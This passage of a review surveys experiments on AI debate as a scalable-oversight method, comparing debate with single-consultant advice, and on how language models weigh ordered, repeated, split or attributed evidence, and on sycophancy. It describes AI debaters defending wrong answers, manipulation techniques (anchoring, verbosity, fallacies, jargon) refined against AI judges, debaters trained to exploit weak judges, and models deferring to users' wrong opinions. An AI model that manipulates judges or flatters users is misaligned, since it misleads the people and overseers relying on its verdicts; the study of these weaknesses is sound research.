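In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate using a small neural network as the judge. The judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. The debaters chose which pixels it saw, but they could not lie about what those pixels contained.

### Pixels from a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues first trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels, so it was in effect a naive receiver that could not allow for pixels being chosen deliberately. In each debate, two AI agents saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, four or six in all, and the winner was the agent whose digit the judge then rated more likely. Before each move, the agents tested thousands of possible continuations on the judge.

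| How the judge got its pixels | Correct with four pixels | Correct with six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar need not name a digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar names a digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to name a digit in advance accounts for about half of the gain with six pixels and about 70% with four. Without this requirement, the liar can wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels resemble. If the liar has to commit to a 9, for example, the honest agent can look for the pixels that best rule out a 9.

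Moving first was a disadvantage. In six-pixel debates where the liar had to name a digit, the honest agent won 87.4% of the time when it moved first and 90.4% when the liar did. When the liar did not have to name a digit, the gap was much wider, with the honest agent winning 67.4% and 81.5% respectively.

Irving and colleagues found that a naive judge can learn more from facts chosen by two skilled opponents than from the same number of random facts. They did not report a run in which one agent chose all the pixels, so their results can't show how badly a lone liar would have misled this judge, or how much of that error an opponent would have corrected.

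Most of the successful lies were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that agents could reveal only pixels containing ink, which kept the honest agent from pointing to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke. Kovařík and Carey's debaters were similarly limited because they could not say that no unsound bolt existed.

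### Quotations from a story the judge has not read

The first clear success for debate in ordinary language involved human debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked people to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story each argued for a different answer. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, but the rest of what they wrote could be false.

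The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for one answer and the judge could ask questions. The researchers assigned the answer at random, so the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference.

Judges did worse in consultancies than in debates, even though they saw more of the story (5.8% of the text on average, compared with 3.5%). A single consultant had chosen all the extra passages. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This is the most direct sign of harm from omission in the early studies, although it rests on only about 13 sessions. Having an opponent did not always bring out the missing evidence. In 46% of the debates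 that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence.

Debate gave no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving the judges, who were right 87% of the time when it was a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their strongest debater, GPT-4 Turbo, drafted sixteen versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and AI judges in 76% and 54%. Without help, people scored 60% and AI judges 48%. The AI judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more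 persuasive but fell as consultants did.

Khan and colleagues also ran a comparison that nearly separates selection from rhetoric. Debaters could only quote the story in one version, only argue in another, and do both in a third. An AI judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. The same was true in consultancy, so even a lone sender did less harm when it could only show genuine passages than when it could also comment on them.

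That result probably understates how much selected evidence can mislead. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which every careful reader had chosen the same answer, so the story clearly supported one answer and a debater on the wrong side had few misleading passages to choose from. A selective sender has much more material when the evidence is mixed, as in the ten-test example, where the manufacturer had four genuine passes to show.

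Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, with AI models as judges. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and software again checked their quotations. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy, although the weakest judge did no better with debate than on its own. Every judge was more accurate when it could read the article itself than when it relied on a debate. These results suggest that an operator who can give the judge the whole evidence pool should do so, rather than have two advocates select from it.

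Kenton and colleagues also doubted that checked quotations were a realistic aid. In Khan and colleagues' results, the quotations seemed to help the judge more than the arguments did. Many real disputes also have no source text to check against. Khan and colleagues accept that without such a check, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

### Judges who can see all the evidence

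In the other six tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge. Debate again beat consultancy, but it gave little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone. Much of debate's advantage in the reading tasks may therefore have come from giving the judge facts it lacked.

A reading of 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong suggests another reason. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other twelve concerned common misconceptions, and in two of those the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

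More recent models can make better use of an opponent under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither copy had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution without a critic.

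The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, including Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6. The score averages how well the judge recognises correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that in all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself.

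In the unsuccessful pairs, adding a critic made the judge check less. Without a critic, for example, the open model gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With one, it did so in only 16–31%, and tended instead to summarise what the two sides had said. Such a judge could fail to use a missing fact even after an opponent pointed it out.

Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing beyond the critic's first statement. Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis. A judge could also check the tasks' answers step by step, which is seldom possible when deciding how much weight to give a selection of facts.

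Having a second model argue against the first may not be the best way to use it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak AI judges answered more accurately with a procedure for resolving disagreements between two advisers than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

### Judges who already have a view

The people in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans who already had views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. They judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. Copies of GPT-4o, with sources to cite, served as the debaters and consultants.

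Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was 15 points for people with mainstream views, but only about 5 points for sceptics, which was not statistically significant.

The small overall change under consultancy was the net result of two large, opposing changes, because people often followed the consultant both toward the right answer and away from it. Only 49% of people who began with the right answer still had it at the end when the consultant argued against it. Among those who began with the wrong answer, 75% changed their minds when the consultant argued for the right one.

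AI judges also did better with debate. GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the COVID-19 claims correctly after a debate, almost the same share as the human judges. When Rahman and colleagues gave it the background and beliefs of particular participants and told the debaters about them, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. They also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

These AI judges may have learned the answers in training, so it is hard to know how much they relied on the debates. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how persuasive an argument was, regardless of whether they agreed with its conclusion. The models rated bare assertions that matched their trained beliefs higher than well-made arguments against those beliefs, and they showed the same bias when judging debates. A model could therefore reject a misleading case about vaccines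 only because it already disbelieved the conclusion. That disbelief would not protect it on a new question, such as which of two suppliers is more reliable.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and less familiar topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed.

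Human accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate but barely changed after consultancy, going from 51% to 49%. The debate group started below chance (50%), so part of its improvement may have been a drift back towards chance. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by vote, accuracy rose from 43% to 63%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

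The effect of debate on accuracy varied widely among AI judges. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before the debate and 90% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could have been chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a true or false belief about the topic in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief fell from 13% to 8%, so hearing both sides seems to have reinforced its mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 4% to 20%.

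### Changing how the facts are presented

A debater can supply facts that its opponent left out, but the way each side presents its case may still influence the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often accused.

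The judges had not read the story. In the first two speeches, each side set out true facts that favoured its case, without interpreting them. Each side then gave one argument speech and one rebuttal speech. The debaters could interpret the evidence as they liked, but they were instructed not to invent facts or use anything from outside the story.

Liu and colleagues made one ordinary debate for each story and 16 manipulated versions. In a manipulated version, they rewrote the argument and rebuttal of one side and left everything else alone. They used four techniques:

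- Anchoring moved information from earlier in the debate to where it would frame the judge's view of what followed.
- Verbosity made the speeches longer.
- Fallacies introduced faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon replaced plain words with technical or legal-sounding ones.

Half of the manipulated versions helped the side accusing the culprit and half helped the other side, so the study could separate the effect of a technique from the effect of the truth. Each of the 369 human judges in the final analysis read one debate and named the culprit, earning a small bonus if they were right.

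The manipulations shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. For example, a side that would win half of its ordinary debates would win about 59% if it used a manipulation and about 41% if its opponent used one.

| Technique | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
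| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No technique had a statistically significant effect alone. The estimates are similar, and too few people saw each technique to tell which ones work or whether some work better than others.

Liu and colleagues first tried each manipulated debate on six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tested and refined techniques, which may be larger than the effect of jargon or long speeches in general. A determined sender could do the same testing, since AI models are cheap to query.

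The study also changed some of the content. The evidence in the story and the opening speeches stayed the same, but the longer speeches included an extra supporting reason, and the fallacies changed the reasoning. Jargon came closest to changing only the wording.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The two stories in which the accuser spoke first may have been easier. Overall, judges were right only about half the time, even though both sides had the full story and instructions to stick to its facts.

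After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed any bias. About 30% correctly identified the manipulated side, and they were less likely to have voted for it than the other judges (48% versus 63%). Noticing a manipulation may help people resist it, but people who had already decided against a side may also have been quicker to call it biased. Among the judges who explained their reasoning, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

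Liu and colleagues told the debaters which techniques to use, so they did not test whether AI systems would discover those techniques unprompted. Training could encourage this. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### How much an opponent repairs

The difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy roughly measures how much an opponent can counteract a one-sided sender. The table shows accuracy in the experiments that report both.

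| Study | Judge | Debaters | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |
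| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 79% |

In every study with capable debaters, human judges were about ten points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single consultant. This average understates how much debate helps judges who would otherwise be misled, because the consultant argued for the right answer half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges' accuracy fell from 61% to 37% when a consultant argued for the wrong answer and rose from 62% to 84% when one argued for the right answer. After a debate, accuracy was 70%, which is 33 points higher than with a consultant arguing for the wrong answer and 14 points lower than with one arguing for the right answer. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges who heard dishonest human consultants were right 60% of the time, 24 points below debate.

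Which procedure is better therefore depends on how often the adviser is right. If Rahman and colleagues' judges had responded in the same way to a consultant who was right more than about 70% of the time, consultancy would have beaten debate. Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they studied consultants that argued for the answer they believed. In the tasks with a hidden article, those consultants were right about 88% of the questions, and judges were more accurate with them than with a debate. When the consultant was wrong, however, judges did much worse than they did in a debate. Adding an opponent therefore reduces judges' accuracy modestly when the adviser is reliable and improves it greatly when the adviser is not.

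*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an everyday user deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. The danger is greatest if the model is wrong or has been reading material from one interested party.

The experiments may also make debate look safer than it would be against a determined deceiver. Researchers usually told a model to defend the wrong answer, and models do not fully commit to that role. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, and Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters on the wrong side often conceded.

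The gap between debate and consultancy also reflects more than how well an opponent corrects for selected evidence. A lone consultant can leave out facts, make a weak case sound strong and state falsehoods, and an opponent can respond to all three. Checking quotations rules out false quotes but not false claims about what the quotes mean. Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of presentation better than anyone else, but they gave judges the same opening facts in every version of a debate, so they did not test selection.

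To isolate the effect of selection, an experiment would have to restrict senders to genuine facts in fixed wording, and compare judges who saw random facts with judges who saw facts chosen by one side and judges who saw facts chosen by both. The pixel experiment met these requirements except that it had no judges who saw only one side's choices.

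## Experiments: order, repetition and the user's opinion

A reasoner that has all the relevant facts can still reach a different conclusion when someone presents them differently. Several recent experiments measure this in language models by keeping the evidence the same and changing its order, how often it appears, or who vouches for it.

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should not affect the conclusion, because multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same answer in any order. The product that passed four tests and failed six has a 31% chance of being good whether the buyer reads the passes first or last. An order effect is a change in the conclusion caused only by the order in which the same evidence is read. Repeating a report should not change the conclusion either, because a copy adds no new evidence.

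The order of the facts can be informative if the sender chose it, for example by putting the strongest facts first. In most of these experiments the researchers set the order themselves, so the model could learn nothing about the question from it.

### The same results in a different order

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) compiled 96,000 biological hypotheses for training models and 6,000 for testing them. A typical hypothesis is that a drug makes a certain gene less active in a certain line of cancer cells. For each hypothesis, the researchers hid the result of the experiment that tested it directly. The model read up to sixteen related results, such as the drug's effect on the same gene in other cells, and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true.

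To test for order effects, they placed one clearly supportive result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. The other nine results were uninformative and stayed in the same order. Across 768 hypotheses, they compared the model's answer when the supportive result came first with its average answer when that result came later. The table gives the difference in decibans. Decibans measure odds on a logarithmic scale, and one pass in the ten-test example is worth 1.76 decibans. The last column shows how the difference would change a belief of 50%.

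| Model | Effect of putting the result first (decibans) | A belief of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 classifier | +1.01 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no written reasoning | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48.4% |

Claude Opus 5 gave the result slightly less weight when it came first. The difference was statistically significant and equal to about 15% of the weight of one pass. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no detectable effect, and the data rule out an average shift of more than about two percentage points in either direction.

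Igoe and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3, an open model, to give accurate probabilities, and they call these versions Ibis0. Reasoning in writing before answering lowered the first-position effect by about half a deciban, both in the original Qwen3 and in a trained version. The Ibis0 classifier, which outputs a number without writing anything, had both the best overall forecasting score in the study and the largest order effect. Good average accuracy therefore does not guarantee protection against a sender who controls how the evidence is arranged.

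A truthful sender could gain by putting its best fact where the receiver gives it the most weight, which would be first for Qwen3 and later for Opus 5. The sender would have to know which model the receiver was, and would gain only slightly against either frontier model. But Igoe and colleagues moved only one informative result among nine uninformative ones, and used no sender trying to win. A sender with many strong facts on both sides has more informative evidence to reorder.

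A small average effect can also hide larger effects on particular questions. Suppose that each ordering of a set of facts shifts a model's log-odds by a repeatable amount, and that these shifts are normally distributed across orders with a mean of zero. Averaging over all the orders would show no bias, but a sender who tried ten orders on a copy of the model and used the best one would gain 1.54 standard deviations on average.

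Earlier papers have reported order effects in language models. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2023) reported that models given conflicting evidence were sensitive to its order. *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026) found the effect in a numerical task, using GPT-4o-era models without step-by-step reasoning. The models saw a few points on an unknown curve and predicted the rest. Lei and Cooper revealed the same points from most to least informative, from least to most informative, or in random order.

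The models' confidence fell as the first points arrived and later recovered. When the least informative points came first, the models stayed confident in their first guess for longer while barely revising it. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for the same task, ended in the same state whatever the order, but the language models' final predictions could depend on it. A sender could use this order effect by opening with true but redundant facts, especially if the receiver has to act before it has read everything. However, Lei and Cooper chose their orders to test the models, not to lead them to a particular wrong answer.

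*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how the order of appointments affected a doctor's opinion in a simulated hospital. In the simulated case, a child develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms soon after an infection, and doctors disagree about whether infections can cause such illness. Language models played a paediatrician and several specialists, who all wrote in a shared medical record. The researchers ran the same sixteen appointments in six orders, three times each, and asked the paediatrician after each appointment whether an infection was the cause. Rheumatologists, who were open to an infectious cause, influenced the paediatrician most when they saw the child early. Early notes kept influencing later opinions even when new evidence contradicted the notes.

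This is weaker evidence of a pure order effect, because changing the order of appointments could also change the information a later specialist saw. The simulation produced laboratory results only when a specialist ordered the test, and each specialist read the notes of those who came before. No one in the simulation was using the schedule to influence the agents, but the study does show how someone who controls only a schedule could do so, because the first honest opinion in the record affects how the others interpret the case.

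### Updates that are too large

Igoe and colleagues also measured whether models adjust the odds they assign to hypotheses by the right amount. If a model's updates are the right size, hypotheses whose odds it doubles should turn out to be true at twice the odds of similar hypotheses whose odds it leaves unchanged. The researchers express the result as a slope, which is 1 when updates are the right size and below 1 when they are too large.

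Every model had a slope below 1, ranging from 0.13 for Qwen3 without written reasoning to 0.89 for one of the trained versions. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in between. At a slope of 0.13, a model's log-odds move about eight times as far as the outcomes justify.

Part of this apparent over-reaction is noise. Models that write their answers give slightly different probabilities each time, and the researchers took only one answer at each step, so some of the measured movement was chance, which makes the slope look lower than it is. Noise cannot explain all of it, because the Ibis0 classifier always gives the same answer to the same input and still had a slope of 0.41.

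Over-reaction makes selected evidence more persuasive. If a naive buyer's log-odds moved twice as far as they should, each pass would multiply the buyer's odds by 2.25 instead of 1.5, and the manufacturer's four passes would take the buyer to 96% instead of 83.5%. The same buyer would fall to 16% after seeing all ten results, when the correct answer is 31%. A one-sided sender gets the full benefit of the exaggeration, whereas some of it cancels when the evidence is balanced. Igoe and colleagues did not test a one-sided sender, so it is unknown how much the over-reaction of current models would add to a real sender's success.

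One experiment tested how well opposing facts cancel. Models saw a supportive result, then a constructed mirror image of equal strength, then both together. The effect of the pair should equal the sum of the two separate effects. GPT-5.6 Sol came within 0.26 decibans of this, but Opus 5 was off by 1.55, nearly the weight of one pass, and Qwen3 without written reasoning was off by 7.54. A debater who answers a misleading fact with an equally strong opposing fact therefore cannot be sure of undoing its effect.

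### Copies and second reports

The rule that a repeated report counts once applies only to copies. A second report from the same source may add some new information. For example, if a laboratory repeats a measurement on the same faulty instrument, the second measurement can correct a mistake in reading the instrument, though not the error caused by the fault.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test around a hidden fact that is either true or false. Two sources each issue three reports about the fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly the errors in a source's reports were linked, from independent errors to pure copies. The prompt stated all the relevant probabilities and which reports shared a source, so Bayes' rule gave the exact weight the reports should receive.

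The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide. The last column gives the correct probability for a reader who began at 50% and saw no other evidence.

| Correlation between one source's reports | Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
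| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Across 2,976 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each came within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct answer in all but one or two. Claude Haiku 5.5 over-counted at every level, and treated three copies of one report as worth about 2.9 independent reports. That would take the reader in the table to 86% instead of 65%. Two older open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave three copies the weight of 3.4 and 5.5 independent reports, respectively. GPT-6 Luna under-counted, and often repeated the starting probability.

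The two successful models reasoned at a low setting before answering, while the others had reasoning switched off or lacked it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the two succeeded because they are stronger models or because they reasoned first.

Telling a model to count each source once can make its answers worse. Shao and colleagues instructed the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were copies, this cut Haiku's typical error from 18 percentage points to 3. When the reports' errors were independent, it raised Haiku's typical error from 12 points to 21, because the model discarded good evidence. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their typical error in the same condition rose from near zero to 21 points. A milder note, which warned against both over-counting and under-counting without giving a rule, did almost no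 harm to any of these models, but it helped Haiku much less with copies.

These near-perfect scores show that the best models can do the calculation when the prompt gives the relationship between the reports in numbers. In a follow-up on 998 of the cases, the prompt described the relationship in words, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the exact answer in only 319 and 435 cases, respectively. Nobody could be expected to match it every time from a verbal description, and both models still gave less weight to agreeing reports when the link between them was stronger.

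A sender who wants to benefit from repetition would leave that description out. Three websites can accurately report one laboratory result without naming the laboratory, and a reader cannot tell that they share a source. Shao and colleagues did not include such a sender, but they point out that the rule of keeping the earliest report is vulnerable to whoever controls the order of arrival. If a source has issued one favourable report and two unfavourable ones, a sender who delivers the favourable one first makes the whole source count as favourable.

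### One page or four

A sender can also split one document into several, which adds apparent evidence without repeating any text. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, tested this on four small open models using real disputed questions and claims. They took 160 words from a single document that supported one answer and presented them, in the same order, either as one record or as four records of 40 words each.

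Splitting the document moved the models' choices towards the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. When the 160 words came from four separate sources, merging them into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. To control for the extra headings and labels that come with extra records, a second version gave every prompt six labelled slots and the same total length, and varied only whether the words filled one slot or four. Spreading them over four still increased their influence in every comparison.

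To measure the effect of adding content, the researchers also compared a single 40-word record with a single 160-word record that included three more passages from the same document. In seven of eight comparisons, splitting the 160 words into four records increased influence more than adding the extra 120 words had. For Phi-4-mini, the extra words added 3 to 5 points and the split added 10 to 14.

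A truthful sender can use this to mislead a model without adding any facts, by publishing four short pages instead of one long page. The operator of a search system can cause the same distortion by accident. Such systems usually split documents into pieces before a model reads them, and the size of the pieces affects how much each document counts.

Liu, Zhou and Wang came closest to testing a sender, using 48 invented pairs of products. For each product, they wrote four records in different styles that restated the same three facts from one marketing brief. They compared these with four records from separate laboratory, user-panel, endurance and service data. Changing the grouping shifted decisions in all four models, but the effect differed between models and depended heavily on the order of the records. They wrote the campaigns to a fixed pattern and did not adjust them to see what worked,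 so the experiment measures a weakness but does not show how far a determined marketer could exploit it.

Other work suggests that repetition can override a model's preference for credible sources. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes a study by Schuster, Gautam and Markert in which models preferred claims from institutions to those from individuals and social media. The preference reversed once the less credible source's claim had appeared several times.

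### The same fact as hearsay

Jhang's own experiment changed only the words that introduced a fact. Suppose you see wet ground and people with umbrellas, and conclude that it has rained. You then learn that there is a water-splashing festival nearby, which makes rain less likely. Jhang used 240 situations like this, each with one new fact that strengthened the conclusion and one that weakened it. Some prompts introduced the fact with "Here is something else you learned" and others with "Someone said that".

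The test covered 15 configurations, each a model and a way of running it. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On average, every configuration changed its probabilities in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points. The hearsay wording reduced this shift in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points.

Some discount for hearsay is sensible, because an unnamed person may be wrong. Jhang makes no claim about the right size of the discount, since the original data record only whether each fact should raise or lower the probability. But a discount should make an update smaller without changing its direction. In the seven configurations of the original test and its first extension, the hearsay wording also led models to change their probabilities in the wrong direction more often.

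A truthful sender could use this by stating favourable facts directly and attributing unfavourable ones. "The product passed four tests, and someone said that it failed six" contains no falsehood if someone did say so, even if the sender has the laboratory's record of the failures. The sender would disclose everything but still reduce the weight of the bad news. Jhang applied each wording to facts on both sides and did not test a sender who used the wordings selectively.

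### What a user's opinion is worth

A user who says "I think this product is good" has given the model some evidence, because people's opinions are often better than chance. Suppose the user is right 70% of the time, both for good products and for bad ones. The opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. A model that gave the product a 50% chance of being good should move to 70%, and one that gave it 10% should move to 21%. Sycophancy is movement beyond these values, so a test that counts every move towards the user as sycophancy would penalise good reasoning.

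The value of the user's opinion also depends on where it came from. If the user formed it by reading the same four test results as the model, it adds almost no new evidence, and a model that updates on both the opinion and the results counts the results twice.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating by comparing three versions of each question. The first gave the model some evidence and no opinion. The second added that a person with a common first name believed a certain outcome would occur. The third replaced the name with "I". A model that treats an opinion as ordinary evidence should respond to the second and third versions alike, so any extra shift in its answer to the third is a response to the opinion being the user's. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a custom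 was acceptable in a given country.

The table gives the average changes in log-odds when the models stated a single probability. For comparison, one pass in the ten-test example corresponds to a change of 0.41.

| Model | Effect of another person's opinion | Extra effect if it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
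| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The extra effect was statistically significant in every model, but its size varied greatly. The two small Llama models reacted strongly to the user's opinion and hardly at all to another person's. In GPT-4o mini, about four-fifths of the movement would have occurred whoever held the opinion. Without the version that gave the opinion to another person, all of that movement would have looked like sycophancy.

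The method assumes that the user's opinion is exactly as informative as a stranger's. This is reasonable when the question is about the outcome of a conversation between other people, but users often know more than strangers about their own work or health, so some of the extra movement could be justified in those cases.

Atwell and colleagues also measured whether the user's opinion made the models' probabilities less consistent. They asked each model how likely an outcome was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From those answers, they used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability the model should give after seeing the evidence. Telling GPT-4o mini that the user expected an outcome raised its typical error by about 10 percentage points when it had already moved too far towards that outcome, and reduced the error by about 10 points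 when it had not moved far enough. Sycophancy can therefore accidentally bring a model that updates too little closer to the right answer, and a test that averages the two cases would show little harm.

The target for that error measure takes account of the evidence but gives the user's opinion no weight, so even a justified response to the opinion counts as an error. The comparison between the user and another person is the better measure of sycophancy.

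### Sycophancy and openness to correction

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested more recent models and reached a related conclusion. They gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a statement supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied who made it.

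The models followed a wrong answer more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, as Atwell and colleagues also found. But they followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. If the user and such a source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their minds usually sided with the source. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy.

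Another version tested whether the models were trying to please the user. Some prompts said that the user would see the answer, and others that only a private grader would. The user's wrong opinion had about the same effect in both cases. The researchers had checked that the models understood who would see the answer, so the result suggests that deference does not depend on whether the user will see it. The experiment does not show where the habit came from. Training on human approval could have taught models to defer in general, even when the user will not see the answer.

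If sycophancy is part of a general readiness to accept new information, a less sycophantic model may also be harder to correct. To test this, Shapira and colleagues added an equal number of questions that the models had first got wrong, along with statements supporting the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%.

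Neither model distinguished well between good and bad suggestions. If the two halves of the test count equally, Opus 5 accepted at most 54% of the credible sources' corrections, and Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of their mistakes. Accepting a mistake from a source with good credentials can be reasonable, since the model does not have the right answer. But the comparison shows that a low sycophancy score can come from resisting suggestions in general as much as from judging them well.

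Differences between models could have other causes, such as how sure each was of its first answer. The researchers therefore also changed individual models' behavior with instructions that warned against deferring to the user but did not mention other sources. The instructions reduced the influence of both the user and credible sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four frontier models).

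They then looked for the cause in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each, they identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported sycophantic answers without being important for ordinary ones, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and wordings, and performance on unrelated tasks stayed about the same. But the models also became less willing to accept answers from credible sources, whether those answers were right or wrong. When they repeated the search using only examples of deference to credible sources, about a third of the weights it selected were the same, compared with 70–85% for two searches based on different samples of sycophantic answers. This suggests that the two behaviours overlap but are not identical.

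The suggestions in these experiments were answers stated without supporting evidence, and many were false. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Atwell and colleagues tested a sender who selected true facts. Their results still suggest two ways such a sender could mislead a model. It could first persuade the user, who would then sincerely tell the model what to think, and a sycophantic model might choose facts that support the user's view. It could also quote real experts who share its view and leave out those who don't. If 5% of a thousand experts hold a mistaken opinion, the sender has fifty genuine endorsements to choose from.

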